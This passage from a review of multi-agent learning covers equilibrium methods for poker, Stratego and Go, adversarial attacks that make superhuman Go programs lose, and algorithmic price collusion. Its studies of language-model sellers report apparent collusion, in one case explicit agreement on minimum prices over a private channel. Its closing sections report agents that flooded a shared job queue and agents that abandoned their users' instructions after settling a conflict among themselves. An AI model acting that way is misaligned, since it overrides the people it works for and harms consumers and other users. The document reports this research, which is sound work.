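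The paper also tested neural networks in a more complex prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating meant reproducing a complicated function. The two networks took turns learning to respond to each other. All 26 runs that started from random networks ended at or near mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against both copies of itself and randomly generated opponents, which taught it to cooperate only with similar networks. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about 56% of the way from mutual defection to full cooperation.

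This training may not prepare a network for every opponent. A copy is easy to tell from a random network, but a network trained to defect could resemble a cooperative one much more closely. The agents must also be able to trust the number, which may require a mediator with access to both policies.

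## How close to equilibrium do trained game-playing systems come?

Programs that play poker, Stratego or Go against people usually cannot read their opponents' policies. In a two-player zero-sum game they don't need to, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent. Many researchers therefore train programs to approach equilibrium, and judge them by how much the best possible opponent could still gain against them.

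### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

In a very simple form of poker, two players each put 1 in the pot. The first player gets a strong or a weak hand with equal probability, and the second player can't see it. The first player then bets another 1 or folds, and the second player calls the bet or folds. A player that folds loses 1. If the second player calls, a strong hand wins 2 and a weak hand loses 2. The first player always bets with a strong hand. In equilibrium it also bluffs with one weak hand in three, and the second player calls two bets in three.

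A first player that uses this strategy wins an average of 1/3 per hand, however often the second player calls. A second player that calls two-thirds of the time loses at most 1/3 per hand on average. The value of the game is therefore 1/3, and neither player has to predict the other to secure it.

Equilibrium strategies in these games are also interchangeable. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, and let u be the first player's payoff. Then

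u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y)

The first and third steps hold because the first player cannot gain by switching strategies, and the second and fourth because the second player cannot. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all the payoffs are equal, and x and y′ also form an equilibrium. If two poker programs from separate training runs have each learned an equilibrium strategy, they will therefore be in equilibrium when they play each other, which was not guaranteed for the robots at the crossing.

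### Measuring exploitability

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define the exploitability of a pair of policies as

expl(π) = ½ · [max_π₁′ u(π₁′, π₂) − min_π₂′ u(π₁, π₂′)]

A program's exploitability is what the best possible opponent would earn on average by playing half its games in each seat. In the poker example, suppose a program never bluffs as first player and always calls as second. When the program plays first, the best opponent folds to every bet and holds it to 0. When the opponent plays first, it never bluffs and earns 1/2. The program's exploitability is therefore (1/2 − 0)/2 = 1/4, whereas at equilibrium it would be zero.

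While the program's policy stays fixed, its opponent faces a single-agent problem. A computer can solve this by working backwards from the end of the game, choosing the best action in each information state (everything a player has seen and done so far). Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that does this in about 30 to 90 seconds for five games, including noughts and crosses with hidden moves, which have 6 to 27 million information states each.

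Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many for any computer to calculate a program's exploitability exactly. Researchers instead freeze the program and train an attacker against it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that this gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because the best possible opponent does at least as well as the attacker and may do far better.

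In poker, a failed attack can reveal little about a program's weaknesses. In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling used a search method to show that leading programs for no-limit hold'em could lose more than three big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) per hand, four times what they would have lost by always folding. The same method lost heavily to a newer program, DeepStack, but that shows only that the method found no weakness in it.

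### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in 2007. It runs a separate regret-matching learner in every information state. For each action a in information state I, the learner tracks

R(I, a) = Σ_t Σ_h ρ_t(h) · [u_t(h, a) − u_t(h)]

Here *h* is a situation the player might be in, given what it has seen. The weight ρ_t(*h*) is the probability that chance and the opponent's policy in round *t* lead there, assuming the player tries to get there. The term in brackets is how much better *a* would do than the player's current policy.

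Suppose both players of the simple poker game start by choosing evenly, except that the first always bets with a strong hand.

1. With a weak hand, bluffing earns an average of −0.5 and folding earns −1, so the first player's regret favours bluffing. The second player does better by calling than by folding.
2. In the next round, the first player therefore always bluffs and the second always calls. Bluffing now earns −2, so regret builds up for folding.
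3. In the third round, the first player bluffs with probability 1/4.

The probability of bluffing keeps changing, but its average over all rounds approaches 1/3, because the average play of low-regret learners approaches equilibrium in these games.

In the earlier side-room example, CFR's weights would have excluded the episodes in which B kept the door shut. The weights work because poker players remember their own actions, so only one sequence of a player's own actions leads to each information state, whereas many routes usually lead to a state in a Markov game.

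CFR produced the strongest exploitability results in any large game. In January 2015, Bowling and colleagues used a variant of it to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, in which bets have fixed sizes. Even the best opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand against their strategy. DeepStack and another program, Libratus, beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in matches completed by early 2017. Both programs also searched during play, solving the part of the game ahead of them.

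In 2025, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, still described methods of this kind as the most successful for games with hidden information, but noted that they need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways.

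### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, build a finite menu of policies for each player. Each round has three steps, as *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) describes:

1. Play the policies on the menus against each other to fill in a payoff table.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the small game in that table.
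3. Train a best response to each player's part of that equilibrium, and add it to the other player's menu.

In the simple poker game, suppose the first player's menu contains only "never bluff" and the second's only "always call". The second player's best response to never bluffing is to always fold, so that joins its menu. The equilibrium of the small game is now to never bluff and always fold. The first player's best response to constant folding is to always bluff. With that policy added, the table of the first player's average payoffs is:

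| | Always call | Always fold |
|---|---|---|
| **Never bluff** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Always bluff** | 0 | 1 |

Its equilibrium is to bluff a third of the time and call two-thirds of the time. Neither player has a better response outside its set of strategies, so the method stops at the exact equilibrium.

Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, see this focus on a sufficient subset of strategies as the method's main promise for large games. But every new policy requires a full training run, and some games need a very large number of policies. Also, when the best response is a trained network, a training run that finds no improvement does not prove that none exists.

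DeepMind's AlphaStar used a related approach for StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information and thousands of actions per match. Its training league contained main agents and "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the others. In 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players. That ranking measures strength against people who were mostly playing normally, so it is little evidence of how exploitable AlphaStar was.

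### Regularised self-play

Ordinary self-play has no menu: a policy learns against its current self, and in games such as matching pennies it tends to circle. DeepMind's DeepNash, which plays Stratego, avoids this by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference policy ρ. If the players choose actions a and b, the first player's payoff becomes

u(a, b) − η · ln[π₁(a)/ρ₁(a)] + η · ln[π₂(b)/ρ₂(b)]

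and the second player's is the negative of this. Training continues until the policies settle in the modified game. The result then becomes the new reference policy, and the process repeats.

Suppose that in matching pennies the two players' reference policies show heads 60% and 50% of the time, and η = 1. Play in the modified game settles at about 55% and 45%. Using those policies as the new references gives 50% and 45%, and the next cycle gives about 47.5% for both. Each cycle roughly halves the squared distance from equilibrium, whereas plain gradient ascent increased that distance at every step.

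Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) state in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that DeepNash is meant to learn an approximate Nash equilibrium. The evidence from full games of Stratego consists of win rates, which were 97% against other programs and 84% against top human players, according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind’s New AI Uses Game Theory to Trounce Humans in ‘Stratego’*.

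Sokota and colleagues' Ataraxos has since overtaken DeepMind's earlier system. During training, Ataraxos keeps a fixed, nearly random reference policy and gradually reduces both the penalty for moving away from it and the size of its updates. Reducing the penalty too quickly made the policy less random and often easy to exploit. During play, Ataraxos estimates the hidden pieces, simulates possible continuations and makes one more small update to its policy before each move. Training cost a few thousand dollars, and the computation for it cost about 1/500 as much as DeepMind's.

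In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer earned a bonus for each win and knew that the program would not adapt, so the match was partly a search for weaknesses. But a person explores far less in 20 games than a program trained on millions of games to beat Ataraxos, so the result does not rule out a serious flaw.

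### Do plain policy gradients work as well?

Ataraxos raises the question of whether game-theoretic machinery is necessary. Its learning rule increases expected payoff, penalises predictable play and limits the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues observed that general-purpose policy-gradient methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) do the same three things. They suspected that these methods had done badly in earlier comparisons because they were poorly tuned, in particular with too little reward for randomness.

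Rudolph and colleagues tested this in their five games with about 7,000 training runs. The specialised methods were PSRO, neural versions of fictitious play and CFR, and the method behind DeepNash. None outperformed the general-purpose methods, and most had clearly higher exploitability. However, four of the five games were similar, every run stopped after 10 million steps, and the comparison included only one version of each specialised approach. They therefore present their results as support for a hypothesis rather than proof.

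Theory offers partial support. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that when a policy-gradient method trains through self-play, at least one policy during training comes close to the equilibrium of a game with an added regularising penalty, though this may not be the final policy.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a policy trained with PPO to play a war game where players see only the area around their own territory. The policy trained only against the current version of itself, for seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, so AlphaStar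 may still have needed its league.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Matches against humans and rankings cannot show how a program would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights. It trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

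The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked that tactic and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and captured the whole ring before KataGo detected the danger in time to save it.

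According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much KataGo searches, and 4,096 is already a superhuman setting. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the attacker plays each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability at this setting was at least 0.95 out of a possible 1. Even with ten million visits per move, KataGo lost 72% of games.

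The attacker lost to human amateurs, and its training used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. People learned to carry out the attack without a computer, and it also worked on other superhuman programs that the attacker had never trained against.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding examples of the attack to the program's training. The May 2023 version beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against later versions. They also built a defended program by alternating, for nine rounds, between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The table includes some results from the project's page on *Iterated adversarial training*.

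| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |

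The defences made attacks harder, and more search usually helped. But each defended program learned to resist particular rings without learning the general idea, which human beginners pick up easily. Tseng and colleagues also trained a program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, and it had the same weakness. They suspect that self-play causes it. Two copies of KataGo rarely build such rings, so games between them rarely expose the error, which persists much as a false belief does in a self-confirming equilibrium.

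Two events in 2026 illustrate how a strong Go program can still be exploitable. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first human to win a series against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. Shin had a two-stone head start, which the newspaper 羊城晚报 valued at about 17 points in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said that people could beat top programs by deliberately playing chaotic, weak-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, according to the news site 凤凰网 in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This was a livestream comment, not a test, but it is consistent with the published attacks.

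### More than two players, or shared interests

Adding a third player can remove both the guaranteed value and interchangeability, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player that differs from both others pays each of them 1. All three choosing at random is an equilibrium, and so is all three showing heads. Everyone averages zero in both. But if one player chooses at random while the other two show heads, it differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 per round. All three are using equilibrium strategies, and the other two need not have colluded.

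Six-player poker has no such guarantee either, but in 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, winning about five big blinds per hundred hands over 10,000 hands. It trained by self-play with a form of CFR, which does not reliably find equilibria with six players. The result is evidence that self-play can work well in practice when players have few opportunities to cooperate, though it does not bound how much five coordinated opponents could win.

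In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe and must form alliances to make progress. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program by self-play, without human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game its strategy was incompatible with those of programs that had learned from human games. This suggested that self-play had reached a different equilibrium from the one human players use.

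Later Diplomacy programs therefore learned human conventions first. They chose actions to maximise

expected payoff − λ · KL(π, human model)

where KL measures how far the policy π departs from a network that imitates human players. DeepNash and Ataraxos use the same kind of penalty to stabilise learning. Here it also keeps the program close to conventions its partners understand. Meta's Cicero, which combined this approach with a language model for negotiation, ranked in the top 10% of players who had taken part in more than one game in an online league in 2022.

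The same caution applies to fully cooperative games. Sokota and colleagues used the methods behind Ataraxos to set new records in Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on limited hints from teammates. Programs that trained together can agree on what each hint means, but a human partner may interpret the same hint differently.

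## Which outcome do agents that share a market settle on?

Like Diplomacy and Hanabi, repeated markets have many equilibria, with prices anywhere from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Researchers can therefore use pricing algorithms to test whether learning leads to an equilibrium and, if so, which one.

### The repeated-game folk theorem

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) models two sellers that offer similar products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to charge about 1.47, which earns each seller 0.223. If both charged the monopoly price of about 1.92, which maximises their combined profit, each would earn 0.337. But either seller could then earn 0.412 in that round by cutting its price to about 1.66.

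Sellers that meet repeatedly can punish such a cut. Suppose both charge the monopoly price until one charges anything else, and then both charge 1.47 forever. If profits lose 5% of their value with each round of delay (δ = 0.95), continuing at the monopoly price is worth about 6.75 in total and undercutting about 4.65. This threat deters undercutting whenever δ is above about 0.39, and similar threats can sustain any common price between 1.47 and 1.92.

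The general result is the repeated-game folk theorem. If players are patient enough, a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can produce any average payoffs that their joint actions can generate, as long as each player gets more than its threat point. Unlike the folk theorem for readable programs, this one applies even when policies are opaque, but the sellers must observe each other's prices or some signal of them.

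Charging 1.47 in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the theorem does not determine which price the sellers will charge. The outcome depends on how they learn.

### Two Q-learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues let two sellers learn in this market by Q-learning, a standard method for single-agent problems. Each seller could charge one of 15 prices from about 1.43 to 1.97, and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round. That gives 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of a situation and a price. For each combination, the seller keeps an estimate Q of its total discounted profit. After charging price a in situation s, earning profit π and arriving in situation s′, it updates one estimate:

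Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate. In round t, the seller picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise charges the price with the highest estimate, so it gradually stops exploring. It doesn't use its rival's payoffs or policy, and no theorem guarantees that two such learners will converge. In practice nearly all of them did, typically after hundreds of thousands of rounds.

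Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π_N is the profit in the one-round equilibrium and π_M the monopoly profit. Across many settings of α and β, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the main setting it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

Even identical sellers did not always reach the same outcome. In 28% of the 1,000 main runs, both settled on the same constant price. In 37% they settled on different constant prices, and in the rest their prices cycled.

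Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a threat of punishment. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round after both sellers had finished learning. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that cut first lost money overall, because it lost more profit during the price war than it had gained from the initial cut.

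Further results supported this interpretation. The profit gain fell to 16% when the sellers cared little about the future (δ = 0.35). It was also modest when they had no memory and so could not punish. After a small forced cut, both sellers lowered their prices further in the next round before prices recovered. A simple drift back to the resting point would not obviously explain this further drop.

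### Punishment or incomplete learning?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. They confirmed that a forced one-round price cut triggers a price war and loses money in 92% of pairs. They then froze the policies and ran further tests:

- They forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival. The rival still cut its price in 960 pairs.
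- They matched sellers against a scripted rival that cooperated until someone undercut it and then punished for ever. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers had undercut it.
- They paired sellers from different training runs. Average prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%.
- They calculated each seller's best response to its partner's frozen policy. Switching to it would have raised the seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average.

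The first test is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, a punishment rule may legitimately react to any departure from the agreed price. They also found that in 914 pairs, prices returned to the same path from all 225 situations, but a rule that punishes for two rounds and then returns to the agreed price would produce the same result. The second and third tests use unfamiliar partners, so they show that the learned behaviour does not transfer, but not how a seller behaves with the partner it trained with.

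The best-response calculation is harder to dismiss, because the gain from switching to a best response would be zero in a Nash equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their main runs were in equilibrium along the path of play, with an average loss of 0.2%. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, that check covered a single price change, after which the seller returned to its learned policy. A seller with a longer plan that anticipates the rival's reactions can still raise its profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also used a fixed training length in their main runs. When they trained five pairs until behaviour was stable, as in the original study, the average gain was smaller but still 10.4%.

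The sellers' reactions therefore deter a simple price cut, but not the best available deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the sellers may be in a self-confirming equilibrium. By the time their policies settle, the sellers have almost stopped exploring, so they never find the deviation that would earn them more.

Other work shows that Q-learning can produce high prices without any threat of punishment. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted algorithms also learned what they would have earned at other prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) discusses high prices among algorithms that have no memory and so cannot punish rivals. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can lock in high prices because they fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable, an outcome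 that economists call spurious collusion.

In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to Asker and colleagues that algorithms that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. The algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) converged to a rule that punishes a deviation for exactly one period, so Q-learning can learn real punishment in at least some settings.

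The dispute matters for regulation. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes to detect and dismantle the learned threats, which would not help if high prices do not depend on them. Separating sellers that trained together might work better, but the effect may not last. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched sellers from different runs and let them continue learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

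The size of the effect also depends on the price grid. With 100 prices instead of 15 and the same amount of training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices fell from 64% to 24% of the way to the monopoly level. In this market, 24% corresponds to a profit gain of about 37%, but Calvano and colleagues found a gain of 70% with 100 prices.

### Evidence from petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, published in 2024. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023), citing a 2020 version of the study, reports that profit margins rose by 28% after a critical mass of firms had deployed pricing algorithms.

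This suggests that the effect also occurs outside simulations. But the researchers had no record of which stations used the software and inferred it from sudden changes in pricing. Prices alone also cannot settle the dispute about punishment, because they do not show how an algorithm would have responded to a price cut that never happened.

### What the sellers remember

Possnig's theory shows that the information that sellers keep about the past can determine whether they learn to compete. The theory concerns Cournot games, in which sellers choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. The shared lane described earlier is a Cournot game if each robot's use of the lane counts as its output. Each robot earns 1 in the one-round equilibrium but would earn 1.125 if both cut their use from 1 to 0.75.

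Possnig studies actor-critic learners, which estimate how good their policy is and gradually move it towards better actions. Each conditions its output on a shared state that summarises past prices. In the two-state case, the one-round equilibrium is unstable under learning when

|BR′ + D| > 1

BR′, the slope of a seller's best response to its rival's output, is −1/2 in the shared lane. D combines how strongly output affects the chance of moving to the other state with how much a change in output affects profit. At that slope, the equilibrium is stable when D is between −0.5 and 1.5. If the state is only the last price, D is zero, so the sellers can learn to compete.

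Now suppose the state is either A or B, and that it switches after a low price and stays the same after a high one. For suitable demand and costs, there is an equilibrium in which sellers produce little in A and a lot in B. In A, a seller is tempted to produce more, but that makes a low price more likely, which would move both sellers to B. In B, a seller is tempted to produce less, but that makes a high price more likely, which would keep both sellers in B. With such a state, the one-round equilibrium can be unstable while the collusive one attracts nearby learners. In one of Possnig's simulations, learners that started near the one-round equilibrium moved to the collusive one.

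### Agents that explore less when they earn more

In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) designed a learning rule whose long-run outcome they could calculate. It extends Foster and Young's hypothesis testing to Markov games. Each agent keeps its policy fixed for many rounds, then with a fixed probability tests its belief about the others. As in Foster and Young's rule, it replaces a belief that fails with a random new one and plays close to a best response to its current belief. The main addition is that an agent also has probability ξ^f(V) of replacing a belief that passes, where V is the total discounted payoff it expects and f is an increasing function.

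Since ξ is between 0 and 1, an agent that expects a higher payoff explores less. As ξ approaches zero, exploration and testing errors become rare, and the agents spend almost all of their time in approximate Nash equilibria. Among these, the rule selects the equilibria in which the lowest f(V) among the agents is highest. The agent with the lowest f(V) is the most likely to abandon an equilibrium, so equilibria last longest when even this agent rarely explores.

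Suppose the two robots at the crossing use this rule, with ξ = 0.1 and f equal to the average payoff per crossing. The table shows how often the lower-earning robot would explore after its belief passed a test.

| Equilibrium | Payoffs | Chance of exploring |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B yields | 7, 2 | 1% |
| Each yields with probability 2/3 | 4.67, 4.67 | 0.002% |
| Both yield, enforced by memory | 6, 6 | 0.0001% |

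Without memory, only the first two rows and the reverse of the first are possible, and the rule selects the mixed equilibrium. If the robots remember the last crossing, they can yield when both did the same thing last time and go otherwise. With δ = 0.9, a robot that goes when it should yield gets 7, then 0 in the collision that follows, and 6 from then on. Its discounted total is 55.6, compared with 60 if it keeps yielding. Mutual yielding is then an equilibrium, and the rule selects it because no equilibrium gives the worse-off robot more.

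Wang and Wu prove that a longer memory never lowers the selected minimum. Agents can ignore the extra information, so every equilibrium possible with a shorter memory remains possible.

The choice of f also affects which equilibrium the rule selects, and a designer could exploit this. Suppose robot B's f is a tenth of its payoff, while A's f still equals its own payoff. Without memory, the lower of the two f values is 0.2 when A goes, 0.47 in the mixed equilibrium and 0.7 when B goes. Because B stays restless even when it earns a lot, the rule now selects the equilibrium B prefers, in which B goes and earns 7.

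Wang and Wu apply the rule to repeated Cournot games and conclude that collusion is "inevitable" under certain conditions. The sellers must be patient, remember enough rounds and receive accurate signals of everyone's output, and some outcome must give every seller more than the one-round equilibrium does. With suitable settings, the lowest profit among the sellers is then higher in every outcome the rule selects than in the one-round equilibrium. If the sellers have identical costs, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the best they could all earn with equal outputs.

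The proof uses a punishment just long enough to make deviation unprofitable. In the shared lane, a robot that abandons the cooperative output of 0.75 can gain at most 0.141 in that round. Each round of punishment at the one-round equilibrium lowers its payoff by 0.125, so one round is not enough, but two are if δ is above about 0.67. This collusive equilibrium gives the worst-off robot more than competition does, so the rule cannot select the competitive equilibrium.

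The claim that the outcome is "inevitable" therefore applies to sellers that all use this particular rule. Each seller needs a model of its own payoffs and of how the market responds, but does not need to know the others' payoffs or policies. The sellers must also change policies at the same time and restart the game repeatedly to gather data. The theorem gives no useful limit on how long this takes. Wang and Wu name another obstacle, the rapid growth in the number of states as memories get longer.

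### Language models as sellers

Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach high prices. Language models reach them much faster, perhaps because they have already learned about markets from their training text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language-model sellers reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording substantially affected prices. The researchers identified the models' concern about price wars as one cause of the high prices, and found similar results in auctions.

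*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) tested whether high prices depend on the opponent. In each round, OpenAI's older model GPT-4 chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs. It saw its own past results and the market's total output and price, but not the equations behind them. The table gives prices relative to the one-round Nash equilibrium.

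| GPT-4's opponents | Runs | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that best-responds to the last round | 3 | 100–101% |
| One other copy of GPT-4 | 9 | 110% to over 180% |
| Four other copies, in a market with firms of different sizes | 3 | 112–132% |

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that GPT-4 was deliberately restricting output. Their evidence is that it could find the competitive outcome against a best-responding opponent, and that it invested close to the optimal amount even when its output was far from the competitive level. The second piece of evidence is weak because investing as much as possible was almost always best whatever the other firms did, which made investment a much easier decision than choosing an output against a changing opponent. High prices alone also do not show how a model would react if its rival expanded, which was the central question in the dispute about Q-learning.

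In the five-firm market, the smallest firm produced more than its equilibrium amount while the larger firms restricted their output, and it earned more than twice its equilibrium profit. When Deshpande and Jacobson made the two largest firms, which together held 60% of the market, best-respond to the previous round, prices returned almost to the Nash level. They see imposing such a rule on large firms as a possible form of regulation.

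Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, followed the change from competition to cooperation round by round. Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro each chose an output and earned x(15 − x − y), which is the shared-lane game with outputs scaled up by five. Competition means that each produces 5, and their combined profit is highest when each produces 3.75. Yao and colleagues modelled each agent as valuing its rival's profit with a trust weight θ, which they calculated from the outputs:

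θ = (15 − 2x − y) / y

An agent with a weight of 0 maximizes only its own profit given the other's output, and an agent with a weight of 1 gives equal weight to both profits. Both agents started with an output of 5. In the second round, the first agent cut its output to 4 while the other stayed at 5, which gave the first agent a weight of 0.4. The other agent then cut its output too, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75 and had a weight of 1.

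When the researchers forced one agent to produce 5.625, the other raised its output to 5. When the first agent then cut production to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75. Cooperation also broke down near the end of the ten-round game. One agent produced 4.5 in the ninth round, and an agent played its exact best response in the last.

This behaviour resembles a punishment strategy more closely than anything in the Q-learning experiments, but the prompt may explain much of it. Agents told to consider only the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium. The example cooperative prompt, which comes from a related bidding game, included instructions to signal cooperation with low bids, match a cooperative opponent and punish exploitation. The trust weights also describe the outputs but don't independently explain them, because the formula gives a weight for almost any pair of choices.

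Groups of more than two agents cooperated only when the agents could see each other's individual outputs. When they saw only the total output, they behaved erratically, even though each agent's profit depended on the others only through that total.

### Markets of near-identical agents

Many sellers may run on the same model, which can make it easier for them to settle on a common price. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs set prices, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings. The report does not give the price levels, so the effect is hard to compare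 with the other experiments.

This similarity is harmful when agents need to do different things. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a shared queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that contacted the queue 30 times per second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, Anthropic's agents also adopted the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which reduced their total payoff.

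Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on shared rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents' prompts and willingness to collaborate.

Newer models sometimes made up their own rule for settling a conflict. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another, and ran 120 episodes per model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers accepted the result even though it meant abandoning their users' instructions.
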